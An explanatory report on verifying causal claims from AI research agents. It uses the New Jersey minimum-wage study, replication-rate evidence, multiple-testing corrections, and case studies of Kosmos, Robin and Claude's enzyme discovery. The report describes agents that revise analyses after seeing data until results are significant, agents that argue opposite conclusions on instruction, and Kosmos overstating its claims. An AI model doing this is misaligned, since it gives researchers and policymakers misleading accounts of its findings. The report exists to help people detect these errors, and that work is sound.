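# Checking causal claims made by automated research agents

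## What these agents do and what a causal claim needs

A research agent is a large language model that can read data, write and run code, and report a finding with little or no human direction. Researchers in biology, medicine and economics now give these agents a dataset and a question. The agent often answers with a causal claim, which states what would happen to an outcome if something were changed. "Restaurants that pay more have fewer employees" only describes a pattern, but "Raising the minimum wage reduces employment at restaurants" is a causal claim that a legislature could act on. Increasingly, the person who has to answer for such a claim did not carry out the analysis.

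In some fields this is already ordinary practice. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Twenty percent used a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files and running programs) more than once a week. The share was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists and 6 percent in public health. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered them access to Claude, Anthropic's model, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. However, use has kept growing since the survey. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications had reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

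### One run, from prompt to report

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, acts on that text. The model writes a command in a set format, the harness executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. A run is the whole sequence from the first instruction to the final answer, and the log is the record of its messages, commands and results. The model draws its words at random, so two runs from the same prompt and data can end in different analyses. It keeps no memory between runs, so a checker can reset it and start again from the same point.

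Suppose an economist wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment. She puts the data files in a folder and writes a prompt, which may spell out the method in detail or just ask for an interesting finding. The agent reads the variable descriptions and counts missing values. It fits a model or two, reads the estimates, changes the outcome variable or the sample, and fits some more. Eventually it settles on one analysis, saves the code for it, and writes a report with an estimate and a measure of statistical significance.

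Gunsilius and colleagues logged about 2,900 runs of this kind on one economics dataset. In 94 percent of them, the agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps. In 97.9 percent, it ran some analysis before it wrote any script to a file, and in 23.5 percent, it edited the analysis script after it had begun writing the report. These runs did not follow the usual order of a study, in which the analyst settles the method before looking at the results. The researchers asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding, which invites exploration, so a stricter prompt might produce runs closer to that order.

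A person normally sees the prompt they wrote and the report, but how much they see in between varies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (what code to write, which commands to run). A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to around ten actions, sometimes more than 100. Users can also approve every action in advance. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users do so in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users grant more freedom.

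Most of those sessions involved software, and Anthropic left out non-interactive runs, so the numbers probably overstate how much anyone sees of a fully delegated data analysis. People can find much of what they missed by reading the log. But the log is incomplete for models that return only a summary of their internal reasoning, which is probably where they do much of the weighing of one result against another.

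The split between planning and execution is also a poor guide to what matters in data analysis. In the study described next, changing how four temporarily closed restaurants are counted moves the main estimate from 2.75 to 2.51, even though that choice seems like a detail for whoever writes the code.

### The New Jersey minimum-wage study

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants (331 in New Jersey and 79 in eastern Pennsylvania) a little over a month before the raise and again about eight months after it. When 39 restaurants did not respond by phone in the second round, an interviewer drove to each one and found that six had closed for good.

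The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the effect, outcome, population and time period. Here it is the average effect of the raise on employment per restaurant, about eight months later, among New Jersey restaurants of four chains (Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers) that were open before the raise. Employment means full-time-equivalent workers, with each part-timer counting as half, and a restaurant that closed for good counts as zero. The estimand does not cover restaurants that never opened because of the higher wage, teenagers in other jobs, or the effect after five years. A report that restates this estimate as "minimum wages do not reduce employment" has changed the estimand without any new analysis.

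The next requirement is identification, meaning the argument, resting on stated assumptions, that the data at hand can reveal the causal effect. A plain before-and-after comparison in New Jersey would not do, because the region was in recession and employment would have moved anyway. A comparison of the two states after the raise would not do either, since the Pennsylvania restaurants were larger to begin with. Card and Krueger combined the two comparisons in a method that economists call difference-in-differences. It needs four averages:

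| Full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

The Pennsylvania change stands in for what would have happened in New Jersey without the raise. Subtracting it gives the estimate:

(21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75

The published figure is 2.76, from unrounded averages. Employment in New Jersey rose relative to Pennsylvania by nearly three workers per restaurant, or about 13 percent. Most of that gap comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group.

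The subtraction yields a causal effect only under the parallel-trends assumption, meaning that without the raise, average employment in the New Jersey restaurants would have changed by the same amount as in the Pennsylvania restaurants. The two groups can start at different employment levels, since a constant gap cancels out. Nobody can confirm the assumption directly, because nobody can observe New Jersey in late 1992 with a $4.25 minimum wage.

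An estimate can also differ from zero by chance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, assuming the analysis was fixed in advance. Card and Krueger's estimate is 2.03 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. This is just below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

The estimate's statistical significance depends on the specification, which is one complete set of analysis choices (sample, variables, model and method of inference). When Card and Krueger kept only the 357 restaurants with complete employment and wage data and adjusted for chain and ownership, the estimate fell to 2.30, with a p-value that Gunsilius and colleagues put at 0.055. When they measured the change as a proportion of each restaurant's size, it was no longer close to significant. Weighting the restaurants by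 their initial employment made it significant again. All of these choices are reasonable, and they reported the results of each. The estimate stays positive throughout, so no version suggests a loss of jobs. Card and Krueger concluded only that they found no indication that the raise had reduced employment.

### Three ways to get it wrong

An agent given the same data could run those specifications in a few minutes and report whichever one came out significant, a practice called p-hacking. Suppose the raise affected nobody, and an agent tests for an effect on teenagers and then on adults. Each test has a 5 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one falls below is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. With 20 independent tests it is 64 percent. Specifications run on one dataset usually overlap, which makes the inflation smaller, but the reported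 p-value still can't be interpreted in the usual way, because its definition assumes an analysis fixed in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that even if the agent isn't seeking a significant result, inspecting the data and revising the analysis in response is enough to make the choice of test depend on the data that the test uses.

Confounding is a separate problem that can affect an analysis fixed in advance just as badly. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can produce an association without causation. The New Jersey economy was nearly a confounder. The state had enacted the minimum-wage raise in 1990, when conditions were better. In March 1992, during the recession, the legislature voted to spread the increase over two years, but the vote fell just short of the margin needed to override the governor's veto. If the measure had survived, the size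 of the raise would have depended on the same downturn that was depressing restaurant sales.

Unemployment rose more in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania during 1992, which is a reason to doubt parallel trends. But a deeper slump in New Jersey would have reduced employment there, so it cannot explain an estimated increase, though it could hide a larger one. The increase could instead come from something that favoured New Jersey restaurants, such as a local rise in demand for fast food. Card and Krueger could check for this because some New Jersey restaurants already paid $5.00 or more before the raise. The new law should hardly have affected these restaurants, while a statewide surge in demand should have raised their employment along with the others'. They lost 2.16 workers on average, compared with 2.28 at the Pennsylvania restaurants with data from both rounds. That is good evidence against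 a statewide surge, but weaker evidence against anything that helped only the low-wage restaurants.

A claim can also fail by being compatible with any result. The conventional theory that Card and Krueger tested predicted that competitive employers would cut employment when the minimum wage rose, so a survey could contradict it. Suppose a report instead concludes that minimum wages affect employment through a balance of competition, employer power and adjustments to benefits. Competition would then explain a fall in employment, employers' power to hold wages down would explain a rise, and cuts to free staff meals would explain a lack of change. Each explanation is a reasonable hypothesis by itself, and Card and Krueger collected data on staff meal programs to examine the last one. But if the choice among them is made only after the data are in, the combined claim rules out no result. A statistical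 model flexible enough to fit any pattern has the same weakness, so its close fit is not evidence for it.

### Checking code and checking a claim about the world

Coding agents built their reputation on software, where mistakes tend to show up quickly. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, contrast this with data analysis. A programmer can run each candidate program against a specification and a set of tests. Each failure eliminates a wrong program, so repeated attempts close in on one that works, although tests miss whatever their writer did not think of. An agent that revises a regression gets no such correction. The code runs and the estimate changes, but nothing in the output shows whether the new estimate is closer to the truth.

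Tests are still useful for the code in a causal analysis because they can catch a misread column, a reversed sign, or a filter that drops half of the Pennsylvania data. But a correct script prints 2.76 for the New Jersey data whether or not the parallel-trends assumption holds. A specification for the causal claim itself would have to include what would have happened without the cause, which no dataset contains.

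Fa and Culjak go further and argue that more analysis of the same data usually widens the range of plausible explanations. To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relation. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported a slope of practically zero (p = 0.855).

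The two agents' written conclusions contradict each other, but their numbers are roughly compatible. In the same units, the second agent's 95 percent interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. This was also a single demonstration with agents acting on instructions, and it concerned an association rather than a causal effect. Still, both analyses ran, and no software test would have flagged either one.

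Testing Card and Krueger's code also wouldn't have revealed one of the later objections to their study, which concerned the measurements. *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* compares their telephone survey with payroll records from 230 restaurants, and finds that employment changes varied three times as much in the survey. Card and Krueger had already estimated that about 30 percent of the variation in reported employment was measurement error, based on mismatched answers from 11 restaurants that their interviewer had called twice by accident.

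Fa and Culjak propose treating what agents produce as hypotheses until experiments confirm it. That is sound where experiments are possible, as in much of biology. But an experiment that assigns state minimum wages at random is unlikely, and existing data can do more to test causal claims than their argument allows. The comparison with New Jersey's high-wage restaurants needed no new experiment. It worked as a test because the causal claim implied a change close to Pennsylvania's, and the data could have shown something different.

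## How often published findings fail when checked

Before checking the details of a research agent's causal claim, a reader needs an estimate of how likely it is to be true. Agents are too new to have a long record, but researchers have spent more than a decade repeating studies by human scientists, and roughly half of the findings held up in new data. That rate is a reasonable starting estimate for an agent that works the way people do, but it is too high for one that searches harder than people do for a significant result.

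### Reproducible, robust and replicable

A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. It is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data support it, and replicable if new data support it. These definitions come from *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the Center for Open Science's summary of the SCORE programme. DARPA, a US military research agency, funded the programme. SCORE researchers drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and tested samples of those claims for reproducibility, robustness and replicability.

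The data and code needed to reproduce a published result are usually missing. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), looked for the data behind 600 papers, but their authors supplied them for only 24 percent. The team then tested 143 papers, rebuilding some of the datasets from public sources. They matched the published numbers exactly for 54 percent and at least approximately (effects within 15 percent) for 74 percent. With the original data and code, the approximate rate rose to 91 percent. An automated research agent leaves a record of its data and code, so a checker should expect to reproduce the reported number almost every time and should treat a mismatch as a serious warning.

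Robustness is harder to achieve. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) found that 72 percent of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when reanalyzed. The median reanalyzed effect was 99 percent of its published size, whereas replications with new data typically find effects about half as large as the originals. An effect that looks large by chance in one sample will also look large under most analyses of that sample, so only data not used in the original analysis can expose the error.

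Language models can already do some of this checking. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the claim and the data for 180 SCORE studies. Among the 169 that yielded a usable estimate, the model reached the original conclusion in 80 percent but came close to the original effect size in only 24 percent. Some of the datasets came from replications, which lowered the effect-size figure. That figure hardly changed (22 percent) when the model got only the abstract instead of the full paper, so the model was probably doing its own analysis more than retracing the published one.

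### What happened when researchers collected new data

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the first large test of replicability, though its title uses the word "reproducibility". Teams chose articles from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals and tried to replicate one key result from each, usually from the last experiment. They asked the original authors to comment on the plan and registered it publicly before collecting data. Of 97 results originally reported as positive, 35 (36 percent) were significant in the same direction when tested again. The rate was higher in cognitive psychology (21 of 42) than in social psychology (14 of 55).

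Small sample sizes in the replications could not explain a shortfall of that size. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. The replications had an average power of 92 percent for effects as large as the published ones, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if all the original findings had been true and accurately measured. But the average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications.

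Economics did better in a smaller test. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, and 11 of them (61 percent) replicated. Effects averaged 66 percent of their original size. Results with lower original p-values replicated more often. Seven of the eight with a p-value below 0.01 replicated, compared with four of the other ten. This sample is small, but the psychology project found the same tendency. A checker has good reason to trust a result with a p-value of 0.04 much less than one with a p-value of 0.004, even when both come from honest work.

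Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, planned for effects smaller than the originals. They first recruited enough participants for 90 percent power to detect an effect three quarters of the original size. If the result did not replicate, they recruited more, until the pooled sample had the same power for an effect half the original size. They also repeated the first eligible experiment in each paper instead of the last, in case authors had learned to put their safest result where replicators would look. Even with these larger samples, they replicated only 13 of 21 results, and the effects averaged about half the original size. Confounding is an unlikely reason for the failures, because the researchers controlled the treatments they compared. Observational studies are also exposed to confounding.

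*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis, et al., 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments, of which 50 were completed. The first obstacle was finding out what the original laboratories had done. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were public for only four experiments. The companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur, et al., 2021), counted a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria. By that standard, 39 of 97 positive effects (40 percent) and 12 of 15 null effects were successfully replicated. The median positive effect was 85 percent smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

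The broadest evidence comes from SCORE. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Counting each paper once, 49 percent replicated. Studies that used existing datasets, as most research agents do, had about the same replication rate (51 percent) as studies that collected new data (48 percent). Economics had the lowest rate, 42.5 percent, but this was based on only 24 papers, and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance.

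When checked, nearly 10 percent of the SCORE papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction from the original. If every original effect had been zero, chance would have produced about 2.5 percent. Some effects therefore probably depend on the setting or the method. This is a different problem from a false positive, and it matters to anyone applying a finding in a new setting.

### The dispute over what counts as success

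Most of the rates above count a replication as successful if it is significant in the same direction as the original. Other definitions give very different answers:

| Percent | Psychology (2015) | Economics (2016) | Cancer biology (2021) | SCORE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the same direction | 36 | 61 | 43 | 49 |
| Original effect lies inside the replication's 95% interval | 47 | 67 | 18 | 29 |
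| Significant when both studies are combined | 68 | 78 | 62 | 75 |
| Typical effect size relative to the original | 49 | 66 | 15 | 42 |

Each definition has a known flaw. The first counts a p-value of 0.06 as a failure even if the effect has barely changed. The second compares effect sizes, so it counts a replication as a failure when it confirms a real but smaller effect, and it can count a very imprecise replication that finds nothing as a success. Combining the studies adds precision, but the combined estimate includes the result being checked. If journals published that result because it was unusually large, the combined estimate is too large as well.

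Tyner and colleagues compared 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 29 to 75 percent, and did not name a best one. A checker should choose a definition based on how someone will use the claim. A legislature that wants to know whether a minimum wage reduces employment needs only the direction of the effect. If it wants to weigh lost jobs against higher pay, it needs the size of the effect, and the second row of the table is more relevant than the first.

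Gilbert, King, Pettigrew and Wilson (2016) objected that some of the psychology replications differed too much from the original studies to test the same claims. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine a honeymoon. Replications succeeded about four times as often when the original authors had endorsed the plan. That could mean the endorsed plans were better, but authors may also have withheld their endorsement when they doubted their own result. *Many Labs 5* (2020) reran ten studies whose authors had not endorsed the earlier replication plan, using versions that experts had reviewed and improved. The effects stayed about as small as before, so differences from the original studies probably explain little of the failure rate in those cases.

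A high failure rate doesn't always mean the research was bad. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) compares preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that selects treatments for clinical trials. Judging such a machine also requires knowing whether it rejects the right candidates, but the replication projects tested few null results.

Tyner and colleagues point out that a study and its replication can reach the same wrong answer because they share a confounder or a faulty measure. So although a replicated association is more likely to be real, its causal interpretation still needs a separate argument.

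### How a few undisclosed choices create significance

Part of the failure rate comes from choices that never appear in the published paper. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated thousands of experiments on a treatment with no effect, starting with 20 people per group. A single fixed test would give a false positive 5 percent of the time. They then allowed choices that many psychologists considered acceptable:

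- Measuring two related outcomes, and reporting either one or their average, raised the rate to 9.5 percent.
- Adding ten people per group when the first test fell short gave 7.7 percent.
- Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect differed by gender, gave 11.7 percent.
- Running three versions of the treatment and choosing which to compare gave 12.6 percent.

"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) showed that an analyst who combined four common kinds of flexibility in collecting and analyzing data had a 61 percent chance of finding a significant effect where none existed. To demonstrate the problem in a real experiment, the researchers had students listen to different songs and reported that "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They got this result by checking the data as participants came in, dropping one condition,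 and adjusting for the age of each student's father.

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, checked more than 21,000 tests from 25 economics journals for signs that authors or journals had selected significant results. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant when its ratio to its standard error exceeds 1.96. Without selection, ratios of 2.0 should not be much more common than ratios of 1.9, so a cluster just above the threshold suggests selection.

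The bunching was worst in studies that used instrumental variables. This method relies on an outside factor that shifts the supposed cause and is assumed to affect the outcome only through that cause. Bunching was also present, but milder, in studies that used difference-in-differences, the method of the New Jersey study. It was milder still in randomized trials and in regression discontinuity designs, which compare cases just above and just below a cutoff. A likely reason is that the first two methods leave researchers more choices, such as the instrument, the comparison group and the period.

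Card and Krueger's ratio of 2.03 falls in the suspicious range, but they also published the versions that fell short of significance. An agent's report may contain only the ratio. A checker should be especially interested in what else the agent tried when an instrumental-variables or difference-in-differences study has a p-value just under 0.05.

### What share of significant findings are true

The false-positive rate is the probability of a significant result when there is no effect. A checker needs to know the probability that an effect is real given a significant result. Calculating that from the false-positive rate requires the prior, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true.

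Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80 percent power, they detect 80 of the true effects. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, 45 of the 900 null hypotheses also come out significant. That makes 125 significant findings, of which 80 are true, or 64 percent. In general:

share true = (prior × power) / [prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate]

The share of significant results that are true depends on statistical power as well as the significance threshold. At 20 percent power, the tests would detect only 20 true effects alongside the 45 false positives, and the share would fall to 31 percent.

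The replication projects allow a rough estimate of how many original findings were true. Suppose a true finding replicates 92 percent of the time, as in the psychology project's power calculation, and a false one replicates 2.5 percent of the time by chance. A replication rate of 36 percent then implies that about 38 percent of the original findings were true. The real share was probably higher, because the published effects were inflated, so the replications had less power than their planners thought.

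We can also consider an agent that tests the same 1,000 hypotheses and keeps searching until something is significant. We assume it reports every true effect as significant, along with either 54 or 98 percent of the null effects. Both rates come from runs in which researchers asked an agent for a compelling finding, so an agent with a narrower task may do better.

| | True effects reported | Null effects reported | Share true |
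|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| Agent, 54% of nulls significant | 100 of 100 | 486 of 900 | 17% |
| Agent, 98% of nulls significant | 100 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 10% |

The agent finds more of the true effects than the fixed test does, but its reports are worth much less. The same calculation in odds explains why:

odds after a significant result = prior odds × (power / false-positive rate)

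For the fixed test, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a significant result raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:9 to 16:9. For the agent, the ratio is 1.85 at the lower rate and 1.02 at the higher one. At the higher rate, a significant result leaves the claim about as likely to be true as it was before the agent ran.

The prior of 10 percent is an illustration, and nobody knows the right value for a particular question. If half of the hypotheses were true, the three shares would be 94, 65 and 51 percent. A claim with strong independent support can therefore still be credible after a poor analysis, but the reason to believe it is the earlier evidence. When an agent generates its own hypotheses by searching a dataset, the share that are true is probably well below 10 percent.

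The 5 percent rate also assumes that the test suits the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents 425 tasks in which an agent has to choose its own statistical test. In one, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, looked for a link between the number of mutations in a tumour and the purity of the sample. It noticed a few extreme values, fitted a linear regression anyway, and reported a highly significant link. A rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, found no significant link. The agent made this mistake without searching for a significant result, so fixing the number of tests would not have prevented it.

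### Correcting for many tests

When an agent openly tests many hypotheses, standard corrections can control the share of false findings. The most widely used is Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among results declared significant (counted as zero if no results are significant).

Suppose an agent tests ten hypotheses and the checker will accept a false discovery rate of 5 percent. The checker sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold equal to its rank, divided by ten, times 0.05:

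| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.460 | 0.780 |
| Threshold | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

The checker then finds the largest rank number at which the p-value is no larger than its threshold. Here that is rank 5, since 0.024 is below 0.025. The checker accepts that result and the four with smaller p-values, including the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.021 is above its own threshold. This leaves five findings, compared with the seven that had p-values below 0.05. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, would keep only two.

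The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones. But it also requires each p-value to be valid on its own, and this fails when an agent has already selected its results. Suppose the agent tries several specifications for each of ten hypotheses and reports only p-values below 0.05. The tenth threshold is exactly 0.05, so the largest p-value passes and the correction keeps all ten findings, even if every one is false.

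Selective reporting also causes errors in less extreme cases. If all ten hypotheses are null and the agent reports the smallest p-value from 20 independent specifications of each, the probability that at least one falls below 0.005 is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The procedure would declare at least one false discovery in at least 63 percent of such reports, instead of 5 percent. Entering all 200 p-values would restore the guarantee in this example, because the agent tried the same 20 specifications whatever the results. If it had instead chosen each new specification after seeing the last result, even a complete list could mislead, because the results would have influenced which tests were on it.

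## What automated discovery systems have found so far

Research agents have reported findings in biology, medicine and economics, and some held up when people checked them, though the checks vary greatly in strength. In biology, a few teams have tested an agent's claim in a laboratory, but often a person has only reanalyzed the same data. In economics, Project APE at the University of Zurich uses a language model to rank its agents' papers. Few teams say how many claims they tried, so it is hard to estimate an error rate from their successes.

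### Kosmos and the reanalysis of existing data

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an objective from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it launches up to ten tasks, divided between a data analysis agent and a literature search agent. It saves summaries of the results in a shared record, which it uses to propose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who built the system, report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in the final report links to the code or paper behind it.

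The makers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists then checked each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They found support for 79.4 percent overall, but the rate depended on the kind of statement (the counts below follow from the published percentages):

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Percent |
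|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1 |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9 |

The last row matters most for causal claims, because the step from an analysis's estimate to "this causes that" is usually an interpretation. That row covers only 19 statements, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 36 to 77 percent. Newer models may do better than those of November 2025. Still, a single discovery in a Kosmos report typically rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall rate around five of them would be wrong. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong.

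Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries, each from a separate run:

| Data | Claim | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooled mouse brains | Brain cells save energy by recycling nucleotides | Compared it with a human analysis of the same data |
| Solar-cell production | Humidity during heating largely determines efficiency | Compared it with a human analysis of the same data |
| Neuron wiring in five species | Numbers of connections follow a log-normal distribution | Compared it with a human analysis of the same data |
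| Human genetics and heart scans | More of the protein SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart | Compared it with a human analysis of the same data |
| Genetics of type 2 diabetes | A DNA variant protects by changing how cells regulate the gene SSR1 | Looked for support in other databases and earlier studies |
| Neurons from Alzheimer's patients | Proteins that surround the cell decline after the protein tau builds up | Repeated the analysis and found a similar decline in other data |
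| Ageing mouse neurons | Loss of certain membrane proteins marks neurons for removal | Repeated the analysis and found similar changes in other mouse and human data |

None of these checks was a new laboratory experiment on the agent's claim. The people who checked were often insiders. In at least four cases, the Kosmos paper's coauthors include researchers from the team behind the original data or analysis. For the neuron-wiring result, the human analysis was already online, so the answer might have been in Kosmos's training data. Kosmos's makers reran the system with models trained before the analysis was posted and got the same findings, which makes this explanation less likely.

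The SOD2 result is the clearest causal claim. It uses Mendelian randomization, a form of instrumental-variables analysis with a person's genes as the outside factor. People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises the level of a protein works a little like a randomized treatment. Kosmos received public genetic data and instructions on which software packages to use. It estimated an effect of −0.231, meaning that more SOD2 goes with less scarring. A human analysis gave −0.258, and the two analyses agreed on 31 of the 32 proteins that each found significant.

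This is good evidence that Kosmos ran the method correctly. But the person and the agent used the same data and method, so both results depend on the same assumptions. The most important is that the variants affect the heart only through SOD2. If they also act by another route, both estimates are wrong by similar amounts. The outcome was a magnetic resonance imaging signal that rises with scarring but can also rise with swelling, so the result does not establish an effect on scarring specifically. Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which one variant disrupts a particular binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position. Laboratory tests were still under way when the paper appeared.

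The diabetes result shows how a long analysis can include a search for significance. Kosmos had a list of 12 proteins that the DNA variant might affect, and it checked several databases for links between those proteins and five nearby genes. One link was significant (p = 0.042) and became part of the proposed mechanism. If this search amounted to 12 independent tests and no link was real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. The wider claim about SSR1 has other support, but this link adds little.

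The result on ageing neurons has the best support from new data. Kosmos found that older neurons in one brain region make less of the proteins that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. When that molecule reaches the outside, it signals immune cells to remove the neuron. Genes for this removal became more active in the immune cells at the same time, and both changes also appeared in a dataset from another research group. But ageing could cause both changes without one causing the other. Replicating the pattern doesn't rule this out, because age would confound the new data in the same way.

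Outside checks of Kosmos are rare. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) audited three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology and judged one well supported, one uncertain and one false.

### Claims that went to a laboratory

Robin, an earlier system from the team behind Kosmos, had a claim tested on living cells. *Robin* (2025) describes the system's search for a drug to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision. The system proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors. It then alternated between proposing compounds and analyzing the results of laboratory tests. Of the compounds tested, ripasudil increased debris clearance the most.

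An experiment like this supports a causal claim much better than a reanalysis does, because the experimenters decide which cells get the drug. But it estimates only the effect on debris clearance in laboratory cells, so the claim that ripasudil would preserve a patient's sight needs separate evidence. The best of several noisy results also tends to be an overestimate, so the size of the effect would need to be tested again. Robin wasn't fully independent, because its data-analysis agent relied heavily on prompts written by specialists.

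Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses through repeated rounds of reasoning, but Mitchener and colleagues note that it neither performs experiments nor analyzes their results. A checker therefore has no data analysis to inspect. Evidence for its hypotheses has to come from experiments that people run afterwards, and a fair success rate would count every hypothesis they tested.

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a molecular biology result that it credited to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents gathered more than 200,000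 of these enzymes, narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20.

One of those systems, which Anthropic named ART, comes from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A report in China's Science and Technology Daily, *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), describes how an agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside one of the enzymes. The agent compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature, and passed the system on for human review. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, short RNAs copied from repeats like these guide an enzyme to its target.

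The result combines three claims with different levels of support:

- ART exists, with an enzyme, a partner gene and an array of repeats about 200 DNA letters long. This is a description, and anyone with the sequences can check it.
- The array is active. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, report that it produces separate short RNAs while the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Scientists at Anthropic did the laboratory work.
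- The RNAs direct the enzyme, as they do in CRISPR. This is the causal claim, and so far the evidence only suggests it. A direct test would change the array and see whether the enzyme then acts differently.

Outside scientists mostly made the same distinction. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results do not demonstrate gene editing or a mechanism. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

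There is also a dispute about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work and says he cannot show that it did, but he suspects that the search drew on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Yoon and colleagues cite the agents' session transcripts, which show Claude picking out the repeats by reading the DNA directly. The dispute matters more for credit than for checking the finding. If Mestre did see the same pattern independently, that is one more reason to think it is real.

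### Project APE and its automated policy studies

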